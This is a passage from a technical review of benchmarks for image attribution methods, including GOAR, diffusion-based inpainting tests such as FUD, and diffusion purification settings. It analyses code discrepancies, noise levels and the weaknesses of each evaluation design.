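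However, the random control is not very demanding. In Bordt and colleagues' digit dataset, a random shift of length 10 would move an image only about 1 along the manifold, while a gradient shift of the same length would move it 3.1. An ideal projection would undo nearly all of the rest. A method could therefore beat the control simply because more of its map remains after projection, even if what remains is unrelated to the classifier. Bordt and colleagues similarly note that, for explanations in general, a random direction within the tangent space looks structured but is unrelated to the model. A stricter control for GOAR would use such directions and scale them to move the image equally far after projection.

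### Where the printed code departs from the text

Park and colleagues print their projection code in an appendix, and it moves the timestep in the opposite direction from their description of step 4. They describe raising the timestep by 0.16T. The code finds the position of the matching timestep in the scheduler's list and adds four to it, but the list runs from high to low. In Hugging Face's *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*, the list for 50 steps starts at 980 and ends at 0. With 25 steps, it runs 960, 920, 880 and so on down to 0, so adding four positions lowers the timestep by 160.

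Suppose the size of v matches timestep 200. According to the text, denoising should start at 360, but the printed code would start it at 40. The code sets the amount of added noise to the noise level at the starting timestep minus the level at the matching one, which is 0.14 − 0.72 = −0.58. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the minus sign makes no difference, and the code adds noise of 0.58 when the denoiser is set for 0.14. Some of the noise would remain in the output. If the matching timestep rounds to 120 or less, the starting position is beyond the end of the list of timesteps and the program stops with an error. Subtracting four positions instead of adding four makes the code match the text.

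Even after that correction, the code adds too little noise. The variances of independent noises add, so if v counts as noise of size a and the target level is b, the code should add √(b² − a²) rather than b − a. For a shift of length 10, it adds 0.54 instead of 0.70. Together with v, this makes 0.57, while the denoiser is set for 0.72. For a shift of length 20, the combined level is 0.84 and the denoiser is set for 1.12. A denoiser set for too much noise also removes real detail, so the projected images would be too smooth, and increasingly so at higher strengths.

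The listing also has errors that prevent it from running. It uses several undefined variables, passes the number of steps under a name that the DDIM scheduler doesn't accept, and expresses the matching timestep as a fraction of 1,000 but later uses that fraction as a list index. The published results must therefore come from a different version of the code, and we can't tell from the listing whether that version had the problems with the direction and the variances. Anyone who reimplements GOAR should take the direction from the text and the amount of noise from the variance formula.

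### The fixed random seed

The code resets its random number generator to the same seed each time it projects a batch of images. If the batches stay the same, each image receives the same noise pattern at every strength and for every attribution method, although its amplitude changes with the noise level. This makes the results repeatable. It also makes comparisons more precise, because a difference between two methods no longer depends on which one happened to receive more harmful noise.

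The images within a batch still receive different noise, which is essential for removing the leaked pattern. If every image received identical noise, as would happen with one image per batch, the noise would shift every output equally in the Gaussian case and would not hide the pattern. In the two-pixel example, the sampler would shrink the leaked shift from 0.1 to 0.0018, but it would also shrink the natural spread across the diagonal from 0.01 to 0.00018. The classes would still be 20 standard deviations apart, although a real classifier might fail to pick up such a faint contrast. It is safer to give each image its own seed and reuse that seed across strengths and methods.

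### Counting errors cumulatively

ROAR's measure, the accuracy of each retrained model, doesn't work for GOAR, because a shift can move two classes past each other. Suppose the images of class A have the value 1 and those of class B the value −1. Shifting both by 1 towards each other puts them all at 0, where no classifier can do better than chance. Shifting them by 2 instead puts class A at −1 and class B at 1, and a model trained on these images learns the reversed rule and classifies them perfectly. Accuracy therefore goes from 100% to 50% and back to 100% as the shift grows, even though the shift is along the direction that separates the classes.

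GOAR therefore counts a sample as lost once any retrained model has misclassified it, even if later models classify it correctly. In this example, the count rises to half of the samples at a shift of 1 and stays there.

The count never falls, so chance errors accumulate in it. If each retrained model misclassified an independent 5% of the samples, the count would reach 40% after ten strengths without any further loss of information. In practice, retrained models tend to fail on the same difficult images, which slows this growth. The total still depends on how many strengths the researcher tests, so two GOAR results are comparable only if they use the same strengths. Of two methods with equal accuracy, the one whose errors fall on different images at each strength also gets a higher count than the one whose errors always fall on the same images. Reporting each retrained model's ordinary accuracy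 next to the count would reveal both effects.

### Are attribution maps directions?

Subtracting v assumes that an attribution map is a direction in image space and that moving an image against it removes evidence for the predicted class. This is true of a gradient, at least for small steps, because the model's output rises fastest along it. Many other methods measure something else. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) distinguish local attributions, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input, from global attributions, which divide the output among the features relative to a baseline.

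Their example is a model that predicts capital from two investments as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The local attributions are the slopes, 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher because an extra dollar there adds more to the predicted capital. The global attributions are each investment's contribution to the total. If someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, these are $105,000 and $10,000, so the first ranks higher.

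GOAR and a deletion test would rank these two attributions in opposite orders, although each is correct for its own question. A shift against the slopes lowers the predicted capital by $10.05 per dollar of its length, while a shift against the contributions lowers it by only $1.99, so the local attribution does better under GOAR. Setting the top-ranked investment to zero removes $105,000 under the contributions but only $10,000 under the slopes, so the global attribution does better under deletion.

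Integrated Gradients is a global method. For each pixel, it averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the actual image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's actual and baseline values. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. Shapley values, which SHAP methods estimate, also divide up a difference in output. A feature's Shapley value is the effect of adding that feature, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features.

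Multiplying by the pixel's difference from the baseline can point a map in an entirely wrong direction. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) illustrates this with the model f = x₁ − x₂. At the input (1, −1), with a baseline of zero, the output is 2 and each feature contributes 1, so Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1). GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, gives the same direction. But moving the input any distance along (1, 1) changes both features equally and leaves f at 2. The gradient is (1, −1), and subtracting it once takes the input to (0, 0) and the output to zero. GOAR would give Integrated Gradients a failing result here even though its contributions are correct.

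In a linear model with weights wᵢ, subtracting a small multiple c of the Integrated Gradients map changes the output by −c times the sum of wᵢ²·(xᵢ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the baseline value. Subtracting the map lowers the output at pixels brighter than the baseline, as intended, but raises it at darker pixels. With a black baseline, no pixel can be darker, so the subtraction never raises the output. With a mid-grey baseline, the changes to the dark parts of a photograph raise the output and counteract the intended drop.

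The same example limits the claim that GOAR is independent of coordinates. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one points along (1, −1), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to that axis. Translated back into the original coordinates, the map points along (1, −1) instead of (1, 1). Subtraction doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but Integrated Gradients does, so GOAR's score for it does too. A gradient avoids this problem because it rotates with the axes, but it still changes direction if we rescale the features by different factors, for example by switching one column of a table from metres to centimetres.

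*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods whose scores add up to a difference in output and that treat each feature separately when the model does, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. For these methods, a positive score doesn't in general imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. The scores depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the image, so for reasonably flexible models, using them to infer the model's behaviour near the image isn't guaranteed to beat random guessing. GOAR's subtraction relies on this inference. Simple gradients are more reliable for very small changes.

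Of the six attribution methods that Park and colleagues compared using GOAR, only plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, output directions. Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT and SHAP output contributions. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently scored best, which may mean that they explain the model better or only that directions are the right kind of object to subtract from an image. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing local and global attributions separately because they capture different aspects of a model.

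GOAR could instead test the local counterparts of some global methods. Without the final multiplication by the input or its difference from a baseline, Integrated Gradients becomes an average gradient and Input × Gradient becomes a plain gradient. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT also multiplies a modified gradient by the difference from the baseline, so it has a local counterpart too. However, GOAR would then evaluate a different map from the one that users of these methods see.

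Gradients also have weaknesses as directions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 and then becomes flat. On the flat part, the gradient is zero even though the feature is the reason the output is 1, so GOAR would have no direction in which to shift the input. The gradient also describes the function only close to the image, whereas GOAR may shift the image far.

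A gradient also need not point in the direction in which the classes differ. Suppose the class y is 1 or −1, and d is a disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1. The first pixel is y + d and the second is d. The second pixel carries no information about the class on its own, but the ideal classifier subtracts it from the first to cancel the disturbance, so the gradient is (1, −1), up to scale. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls a pixel like this a suppressor and proves that the gradient of an optimal classifier gives it weight. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) similarly observes that a linear model's weights filter out disturbances and do not, in general, align with the signal.

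If we ignore the projection, GOAR would score the signal direction (1, 0) above the true gradient. Shifting each image against its class's gradient until the two pixels are equal leaves both at d + y/2, from which a retrained classifier can still identify the class in about 69% of cases. Shifting along (1, 0) until the pixels are equal leaves both at d, and accuracy falls to 50%. But (1, 0) describes the original classifier less accurately than the gradient does, because it omits the second pixel, which the classifier uses. Retraining gives higher scores to maps that describe how the classes differ in the data, which may not be how the original model tells them apart.

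Park and colleagues accept that pixel removal is a reasonable test when the aim is to rank individual pixels by importance rather than find meaningful directions in the data. Most people who look at a heatmap want such a ranking, and for contribution scores such as Shapley values, removing pixels matches what the scores mean. The tie that Park and colleagues point out between (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) remains, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which pixels to look at first.

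## Filling masked regions with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also repair the images in an ordinary deletion test. It generates new content for the masked pixels and keeps the rest exactly as they are, rather than projecting the whole image. The unchanged classifier then receives a complete image. Zhu and colleagues' FUD test works this way. The approach preserves the remaining evidence, but the diffusion model may redraw the object that the test was supposed to remove.

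### What inpainting keeps and what it can bring back

In the two-pixel example, whole-image projection turned the blacked-out image (−1, 0.6) into about (−0.19, −0.16). The projection changed the right pixel, which a deletion test is meant to leave unchanged, and kept most of the darkening.

Inpainting keeps the right pixel at 0.6 and replaces the left one with a value drawn from those that occur next to a right pixel of that value. In this example, such left-pixel values have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.014, so the result is almost exactly the original image, (0.6, 0.6). The output of a model that returns only the left pixel's value would therefore hardly change, and the test would wrongly indicate that the model does not use that pixel.

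Likewise, if the mask covers one eye of a dog in a photograph, a good generator can draw a new one that fits the rest of the face.

This behaviour follows from what inpainting estimates. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the prediction without a region as an average over plausible fills:

p(c | k) = average of p(c | k, r) over fills r drawn from p(r | k)

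Here c is the class, k the kept pixels and r the content of the removed region. Sarpong and Commey describe this conditional definition, under which removing a pixel matters only if the other pixels don't already imply its value. Each generated fill is one sample from the distribution being averaged over, so a precise estimate needs several fills.

### Generated fills before diffusion models

Chang and colleagues used generated fills mainly to produce explanations, by searching for small regions that determine the classifier's output. Their strongest generator was a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a later survey of removal-based explanations, lists their method as the one that uses a conditional generative model to supply the missing features.

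Chang and colleagues also ran an early deletion test with generated fills. On 1,533 ImageNet photographs, they removed pixels in order of their scores, filled the gaps with the same generator and counted how many pixels it took to lower the class score by a given percentage. Their own maps needed the fewest pixels. They acknowledge that maps made with a generator may have an advantage in a test that uses the same one. However, maps they made with two other context-based fills also beat maps based on blur or random colours.

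Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, built an inpainter called DeepFill-v1 into three attribution methods. One was LIME, which hides random sets of image segments and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. When LIME greyed out the segments, the classifier assigned about 20.5% of the altered images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When the segments were inpainted instead, the predictions were spread almost evenly across classes.

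They also measured how well different fills remove an object. They masked the bird in 1,000 photographs and counted how often a classifier still gave the correct label:

| Fill | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting removed more evidence than blur or grey did, partly because it also erased the bird's outline. Noise removed even more, but it leaves an unrealistic image.

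Inpainting worked much less well when Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and replaced the background instead. The inpainter, DeepFill-v1, added feathers and beaks to the scenery. They point out that it had not been trained for this task. FUD also keeps the important pixels and generates the rest, but it uses a more recent kind of generator.

Inpainting has since spread to more specialised images. *IBO* (2024) uses inpainting to evaluate explanations of tissue-sample classifiers, as an alternative to filling masked regions with black, an average colour or interpolated values.

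### Inpainting with an ordinary diffusion model

A diffusion model needs no special training to fill holes. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, use a model that has learned only to generate whole images:

1. Start with pure noise across the whole image.
2. Run one denoising step.
3. Take the original pixels outside the mask, add noise at the new, lower level, and paste them over the result.
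4. Repeat until no noise is left.

Step 3 applies the forward-process formula to the kept pixels. In the version in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), the last step adds no noise, so the kept pixels end with exactly their original values. The listing in *RePaint* omits the square root in the noise term, so Ho and colleagues' formula is safer to implement.

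Because the masked region starts as pure noise, the colour of the hole leaves no trace in the output, unlike in whole-image projection.

The basic procedure often fills the region with the right texture but the wrong content. In one picture of a dog, it fills the hole with matching fur that makes no sense at that position. Lugmayr and colleagues explain that step 3 adds noise to the kept pixels without regard to the generated ones, so every step introduces a new mismatch. *TD-Paint* (2024) adds that the kept pixels carry little information in the early steps, when they are very noisy.

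Lugmayr and colleagues reduce the mismatch by repeatedly adding noise back to the image and denoising it again. The benefit levels off at about ten repetitions, and the extra steps make inpainting much slower. This mismatch matters especially in a deletion test, because misplaced fur may still be evidence for "dog".

### How the fill changes the ranking of attribution methods

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the result of a deletion test depends on the fill. They compared five fills: the average colour of the dataset, patches from a random training image, a colour sampled from the same image, a classical inpainting algorithm, and diffusion inpainting with RePaint. They ran the test both with the most important patches removed first and with the least important removed first.

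Their opening example ranks three methods: Integrated Gradients, saliency (the size of the plain gradient) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network. The order from best to worst was:

| Patches removed first | Fill from training images | Diffusion fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
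| Least important | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |

Changing the fill moves Integrated Gradients from first place to last when the test removes the most important patches first, and from last to first when it removes the least important patches first. Across 40 combinations of fill, patch size and classifier, Blücher and colleagues obtained 17 different rankings with the first removal order and 23 with the second, so a researcher could make almost any method look good by choosing the set-up.

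The fills themselves were tested by removing patches at random and averaging the classifier's probability for the original class over all levels of removal. A high average is treated as a sign that the classifier can still use the remaining patches. Diffusion fills consistently had the highest average. Fills made of patches from training images scored poorly because, although each patch is natural on its own, it doesn't match the rest of the picture.

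However, the average would also be high if the diffusion model redrew the removed evidence. One experiment suggests that this isn't the main cause. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so it can leave patches out without anything new entering the image. Its confidence with patches left out closely tracked its confidence with diffusion fills, and its internal activations were similar. This is reassuring for random patches, but a test that removes only part of an object gives the generator more context for redrawing the missing part.

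For the same total masked area, many small holes are easier to fill realistically than a few large ones, because each hole has more context nearby. This context also makes the original content easier to restore. Attribution maps with scattered high scores tend to produce small holes.

The model can also fill a hole with a recognisable object from another class, and the classifier may then respond to that object. Blücher and colleagues call this effect "natural image bias". They suggest averaging over several fills, which multiplies the computation required.

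Their main remedy is to score a map by the area between two confidence curves, one from removing the most important patches first and the other from removing the least important first. With a good map, confidence falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. A random ranking of patches scores zero with any fill. Scoring this way reduced the number of different method rankings across the 40 set-ups to seven, and the remaining disagreements concerned neighbouring, low-ranked methods. This agreement removes much of the freedom to pick a favourable set-up, though it doesn't prove that the ranking is right.

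### How FUD builds its test images

FUD combines diffusion inpainting with a measure against helpful fills. To score an attribution map, it proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the pixels with the highest scores and mask the rest. The mask M is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for the others.
2. Fill the masked region with Gaussian noise: x_T = M · x + (1 − M) · ε.
3. Denoise the image by one step, then overwrite the kept pixels with their original values.
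4. Repeat step 3 until no noise is left. For part of the run, also push the image away from the class that the classifier originally predicted.
5. Run the classifier on the finished image and record its confidence in the original class.
6. Repeat with fewer and fewer kept pixels.

A map does well if confidence stays high as the share of the image it keeps shrinks. The push in step 4 is meant to prevent the generator from adding its own evidence for the class, known as hallucinated class evidence. Suppose a map keeps only the head of a black cat. The diffusion model may well draw a black body, and the map would then get credit for evidence it didn't select. Zhu and colleagues criticise the earlier methods with generated fills for having no safeguard against this.

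They derive the procedure from an update rule with three terms:

update direction = ∇ log P(xₜ) − ∇ log P(y | xₜ) + ∇ log P(x | xₜ, M)

- The first term is the score, which the diffusion model supplies. It moves the image towards realistic images.
- The second contains the gradient of the tested classifier's log probability for the class y. Subtracting it makes that class less likely.
- The third ties the kept pixels to their original values. If kept pixels could deviate by Gaussian noise of variance σ², this term would be M · (x − xₜ)/σ². It grows without limit as σ goes to zero, so FUD overwrites the pixels instead.

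RePaint brings the kept pixels to the current noise level before pasting them in, while FUD's pseudocode pastes them in clean and at full strength. But the forward process shrinks pixel values as it adds noise, and the denoiser is trained on these shrunken values. Midway through the run, where √ᾱₜ is 0.5, it therefore treats a kept pixel with the value 0.6 as a noisy version of 1.2, which is brighter than white. The denoiser may then fill the masked region to match a kept region with exaggerated contrast. Zhu and colleagues mention contrast changes in their sample images and attribute them to inpainting in general, but this mismatch could contribute.

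### What "no new evidence" means in the formula

The second term doesn't quite follow from its derivation. Zhu and colleagues introduce a hypothetical probability P̃ whose gradient is the opposite of the gradient of P(y | xₜ). The natural choice is the probability of all other classes, 1 − P. The gradient of its logarithm is

∇ log(1 − P) = −P/(1 − P) · ∇ log P

FUD's rule leaves out the factor P/(1 − P), so it matches the derivation only when the class probability P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, the factor is about 0.01, and FUD pushes roughly a hundred times harder than the derivation supports.

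Neither version stops lowering the class probability once it reaches the level that the kept pixels support. If the cat's head alone supports "black cat" with a probability of 0.7, a neutral fill should leave the probability near 0.7. The classifier term keeps pushing the probability lower, so it can add evidence against the class as well as prevent new evidence for it.

### When the classifier term is active

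Zhu and colleagues delay the classifier term because the tested classifier was trained on clean images. Its gradient on a very noisy image is unreliable and may push the image further from the data manifold. Training a classifier to give useful gradients on noisy images takes extra work and lowers its accuracy, and evaluators can't require this when testing existing models. The appendix therefore describes using the term only for the last 5% of 1,000 steps, below timestep 50.

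The pseudocode does the opposite. Its timestep counts down from T to 1, and the loop includes the classifier gradient whenever the timestep is at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 50, the gradient would be used only in the first 95% of the run. The gradient's sign is correct, so swapping the two branches makes the pseudocode match the appendix.

The main text describes a different schedule, which runs the diffusion model alone for "about 5% of the remaining sampling steps" and then switches the term on, before features of the original class have appeared in the fill. That reason only makes sense for an early switch, because by timestep 50 the noise level on a standard linear schedule is about 0.17 and any new beak or paw already has its shape. After the first 5% of the steps, however, the noise is still almost a hundred times as strong as the image, so the classifier's gradient means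 very little. Switching somewhere in between would reduce one problem but worsen the other.

In the supporting experiment, Zhu and colleagues generated 500 images at each removal level and tracked AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups. It stayed flat until the classifier term started, then rose sharply and levelled off within 30 to 40 steps. They call the 5% schedule the best but compare it with no other, so the experiment doesn't show which schedule is best. They also describe the AUROC as relating the classifier's confidence to the share of kept pixels, but that share is constant within each curve, so it is unclear which two groups the measure separates.

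The plot of these curves spans only 100 steps. If these are sampler steps, the last 5% would be five steps, but the rise takes 30 to 40, so the switch may have happened earlier than the appendix states. Anyone who reimplements FUD should report the schedule and try several.

### Guidance settings

The listed settings add a second source of class information. FUD's generator is unconditional, meaning it takes no label as input, but Zhu and colleagues steer it with a separate pre-trained classifier at a guidance scale of 4.0 and with "classifier-free guidance" at a weight of 2.0.

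Guidance normally pushes an image towards a chosen class. Pushing towards the original label would insert the evidence that FUD is supposed to exclude, while pushing away from it would duplicate the classifier term using a model other than the one under test. The description gives neither the target class nor the direction. Classifier-free guidance is also puzzling because it combines a network's predictions with and without a label, and an unconditional generator only makes predictions without one. The settings may describe a general configuration that FUD doesn't fully use, but they matter enough that anyone reimplementing FUD should check them in the code.

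### Hard and soft masks

Zhu and colleagues also tested a soft mask, which lets the kept pixels vary slightly instead of overwriting them. They compared it with the hard mask on images with half the pixels masked according to Integrated Gradients. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared difference between two images falls, was 34.0 decibels with the hard mask and 27.6 with the soft one. Structural similarity was 0.948 with the hard mask and 0.830 with the soft one. They concluded that hard masks give more realistic images and made them the default.

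If PSNR was measured against the original photograph, as seems likely, the comparison favours the hard mask. Overwriting the kept half with the original pixels guarantees zero error there, while the soft mask adds some. The higher PSNR is therefore not evidence of greater realism, although keeping those pixels exact is still a good reason to use a hard mask.

The PSNR of 34.0 corresponds to a typical error of about 2% of the brightness range over the whole image. Since the kept half has no error, the generated half was off by about 2.8%, or seven of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. The diffusion model had reconstructed the "removed" half almost completely, which is a warning sign for a test that is supposed to remove information. Integrated Gradients produces scattered masks, which leave plenty of context around each hole, so compact masks would probably give a lower PSNR.

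### Can the classifier term create adversarial content?

The classifier term uses the tested model's gradient to lower the model's confidence, as many adversarial attacks do. FUD could therefore produce images that score very low for a class despite little visible evidence against that class. The confidence would then depend more on how easily the fill can fool the model and less on the quality of the map.

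Chang and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched for regions whose removal lowers a class score. There are many ways to change an image so that the score of one of the 999 other ImageNet classes rises, and adversarial examples rely on this. Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts in this search than in a search for regions that preserve the score, and they used the latter in most of their experiments.

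By a rough calculation, the necessary change can be very small. Suppose the term acts from a noise level of 0.17 down to zero, without extra scaling. In directions where realistic images vary much more than the noise, it moves the image by about 0.015 times the gradient. If the gradient in those directions has a constant length of 12, the image shifts by 0.18 and the probability of the class falls by a factor of more than eight. Spread over half the values of a 256 × 256 colour image, this shift is less than a tenth of one brightness level per value.

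The diffusion model removes part of this adversarial content, as it does in purification. But the classifier term changes the image again at every step, and near the end little noise remains to hide those changes. How much adversarial content survives has to be measured, and Zhu and colleagues don't report FUD scores without the classifier term. Comparing scores with and without it would show how strongly it affects the ranking. A second, independently trained classifier could help identify the cause. If confidence collapses only in the tested model, the fill is probably adversarial.

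Taking the gradient from a different classifier would also reduce the risk, because attacks on one model work less reliably on another. However, the second classifier may not respond to the evidence that the tested one uses.

### Why FUD scores only one direction

Zhu and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. They always keep the important pixels and never run the reverse test, which would keep only the unimportant ones, because the classifier term would then "amplify adversarial effects and destabilise the metric". It would be hard to tell whether confidence fell because the pixels were unimportant or because of the classifier term. They also consider the reverse test uninformative, since a few patches of grass don't show whether a cat is black or white.

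The restriction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Strong evidence in the kept pixels makes the class harder to suppress, but the same term still acts on every generated pixel. When only 10% of the image remains, the generator can push the other 90% toward or away from the class. A poor map also keeps weak evidence by definition, so its images resemble the ones Zhu and colleagues want to avoid. Their description isn't fully consistent either, because the image-quality experiments mask the top-ranked pixels.

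The results of Blücher and colleagues raise a further doubt about this choice. Keeping the important pixels is the same as removing the least important first. With a realistic fill, confidence stays fairly high even when random pixels are removed, so a good map has little room to do better. If random removal leaves an average confidence of 0.6, a perfect map can gain at most 0.4 when the least important pixels are removed first, compared with 0.6 when the most important are removed first. In their experiments, more reliable fills reduced the differences between attribution methods when the least important patches were removed first (a correlation of −0.92) and increased them when the most important were removed first (0.88).

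FUD's classifier term lowers the classifier's confidence, which leaves more room for scores to differ between maps, but those differences then depend on a term that may be adversarial. Zhu and colleagues scored eleven methods, with results from 0.21 to 0.35, but did not include a random ranking for comparison.

A simpler design would drop the classifier term, average over several fills and use the area between the two directions' curves as the score. Dropping the term removes the instability in the reverse test that worried Zhu and colleagues. The patches of grass also become useful, because a good map should leave images in which the classifier finds no cat. Any evidence the generator adds regardless of the map would raise both curves and largely cancel in the difference, but evidence it reconstructs from the kept pixels would not cancel.

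## Choosing the diffusion model, the noise level and the sampler

Most findings on how to choose a diffusion model, noise level and sampler come from purification, which succeeds when the classifier outputs the original label again. An explanation test instead tries to remove the evidence for that label, so a projection that restores the evidence invalidates the test.

### The diffusion model's training data

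Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, measured what happens when the diffusion model and the test images come from different datasets. They applied DiffPure to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes:

| Test images | Diffusion model's training data | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
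| CIFAR-10 | No purification | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.58% | 89.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.50% | 69.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | No purification | 81.66% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 61.98% | 61.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.00% | 40.00% |

The mismatch lowered accuracy on attacked images by about 20 percentage points in both directions. In the text, Chen and Lu describe the fall from 89.45% to 69.00% as a transfer to CIFAR-100, but the table's caption and the 94.78% baseline show that the test images came from CIFAR-10.

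Clean accuracy, however, rose almost to its level without purification. The mismatched models seem to have purified weakly, changing the images too little to remove the attack. If they had pulled images towards the wrong dataset, clean accuracy should have fallen too. Chen and Lu don't explain the rise, and different settings between runs could also have caused it. Either way, choosing a diffusion model by clean accuracy alone would have meant picking the worse purifier both times.

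In a retraining test, projection this weak would not stop class information from leaking, and the leakage would most hurt methods whose maps share a strong pattern within each class.

A mismatched model can also change too much, like the diffusion model that lightens black sheep. If projection erases a feature that the classifier relies on, even from unaltered images, then deleting the region marked by a correct map removes nothing more. That map may then score no better than one that marks the background.

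A diffusion model and a classifier can learn different ranges of normal images even when they are trained on the same photographs. Classifiers often train on randomly recoloured, rotated or blended copies, but diffusion models usually don't, because they would learn to generate such images. When Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet photographs to match 20 other pictures, diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as a network trained directly to undo attacks. Nie and colleagues also list sensitivity to colour as a limitation of DiffPure.

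The safest choice is a diffusion model trained on the classifier's own dataset, without class labels or the test images. A class label would guide the model towards restoring evidence for that class, and a model that has memorised a test image could restore the part that the test removed. Tests that retrain the classifier also project its training images, so memorisation is a risk for those images too. One precaution is to train a separate diffusion model on each half of the data and project each image with the model that wasn't trained on it, although each model then has less training data.

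### The noise level

The noise has to be strong enough to remove the off-manifold component, but not so strong that it rewrites the content whose removal the test measures. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) tested three noise levels on ImageNet with three classifiers, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-B (a transformer) and Swin-B (a hybrid of the two). The timesteps were 0.1, 0.125 and 0.15 of the full forward process, which correspond to noise levels of about 0.34, 0.43 and 0.52 on the linear schedule.

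| Classifier | Timestep | Clean accuracy without purification | Clean accuracy after purification | Accuracy on attacked images after purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 78.13% | 73.05% | 63.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.125 | 78.13% | 72.66% | 65.39% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 76.69% | 70.08% | 65.58% |
| ViT-B | 0.1 | 79.10% | 75.78% | 74.26% |
| ViT-B | 0.125 | 79.10% | 76.56% | 74.84% |
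| ViT-B | 0.15 | 80.47% | 75.96% | 74.74% |
| Swin-B | 0.1 | 84.96% | 80.27% | 79.41% |
| Swin-B | 0.125 | 84.96% | 78.32% | 78.71% |
| Swin-B | 0.15 | 84.57% | 78.83% | 77.34% |

Without purification, accuracy on attacked images was 7–8% for ResNet-50 and below 1% for ViT-B and Swin-B, so all three noise levels removed most of the attacks' effect. Amerehi and Healy report an average clean-accuracy loss at timestep 0.15 of 8.62% for ResNet-50, 5.60% for ViT-B and 6.79% for Swin-B. These are relative losses, equal to 6.6, 4.5 and 5.7 percentage points.

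More noise helped ResNet-50 on attacked images, made little difference to ViT-B and slightly hurt Swin-B. The researchers used subsets of 512 images, so a gap of one or two points may be chance, and the table doesn't show which noise level is best.

These results apply to explanation tests only by analogy, because the attacks were nearly invisible and high accuracy on attacked images means that the classifier predicted the original label again. The loss of accuracy on clean images is more directly relevant because it involves no attack. At timestep 0.15, at least one image in 16 lost its correct ResNet-50 label just by passing through the diffusion model.

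The best noise level also depends on how the image was changed. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues got the highest accuracy at timestep 0.075 for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, 0.1 for attacks that limit the total length of the change, and 0.15 for attacks that distort the image's geometry. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased.

The per-pixel attacks changed each value by at most 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1. Timestep 0.075 adds noise of about 0.26, roughly four times as much. At the same ratio, a GOAR shift of length 10 would need a noise level of 0.74, close to the 0.72 that GOAR uses. A shift of length 20 would need about 1.5, but GOAR uses 1.12. GOAR's projection may therefore be too weak for its largest shifts, although this comparison is rough because it uses the maximum change for the attacks and the average change for GOAR.

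The noise level also has an upper limit, because enough noise changes the subject of the picture. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) describes a sudden change of class at intermediate timesteps, after which some low-level features of the original image remain. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places this transition at 0.6 to 0.7 of the full forward process, based on 344 images and 128 runs per image. Individual images can lose their class much earlier, as the clean-accuracy losses show. Pixel similarity is an unreliable guide to whether the class has changed, since an image can keep its texture and still change class.

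The same noise level hides less in a higher-resolution image. An object in a 256 × 256 image covers 64 times as many pixels as the same object in a 32 × 32 image, and averaging over 64 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of eight. The suitable level also depends on the label being predicted. For detecting eyeglasses in high-resolution face photographs, Nie and colleagues used timesteps of 0.4 and 0.5 and had a clean accuracy of about 94%. Researchers therefore need to choose the level again for each dataset and task.

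### Deterministic or stochastic sampling

Park and colleagues chose the deterministic DDIM sampler for GOAR to avoid altering important signals in the original image. The main alternative is DDPM, the original sampler of Ho and colleagues, which adds fresh noise after each step.

The Gaussian case shows the trade-off. With small steps, DDPM draws a random clean image from those that could have produced the noisy one. It therefore shrinks deviations as much as the one-step estimate does, and its fresh noise restores the missing spread. At a noise level of 0.56, the two samplers compare as follows:

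| | DDIM | DDPM |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation kept where V = 1 | 87% | 76% |
| Deviation kept where V = 0.0001 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
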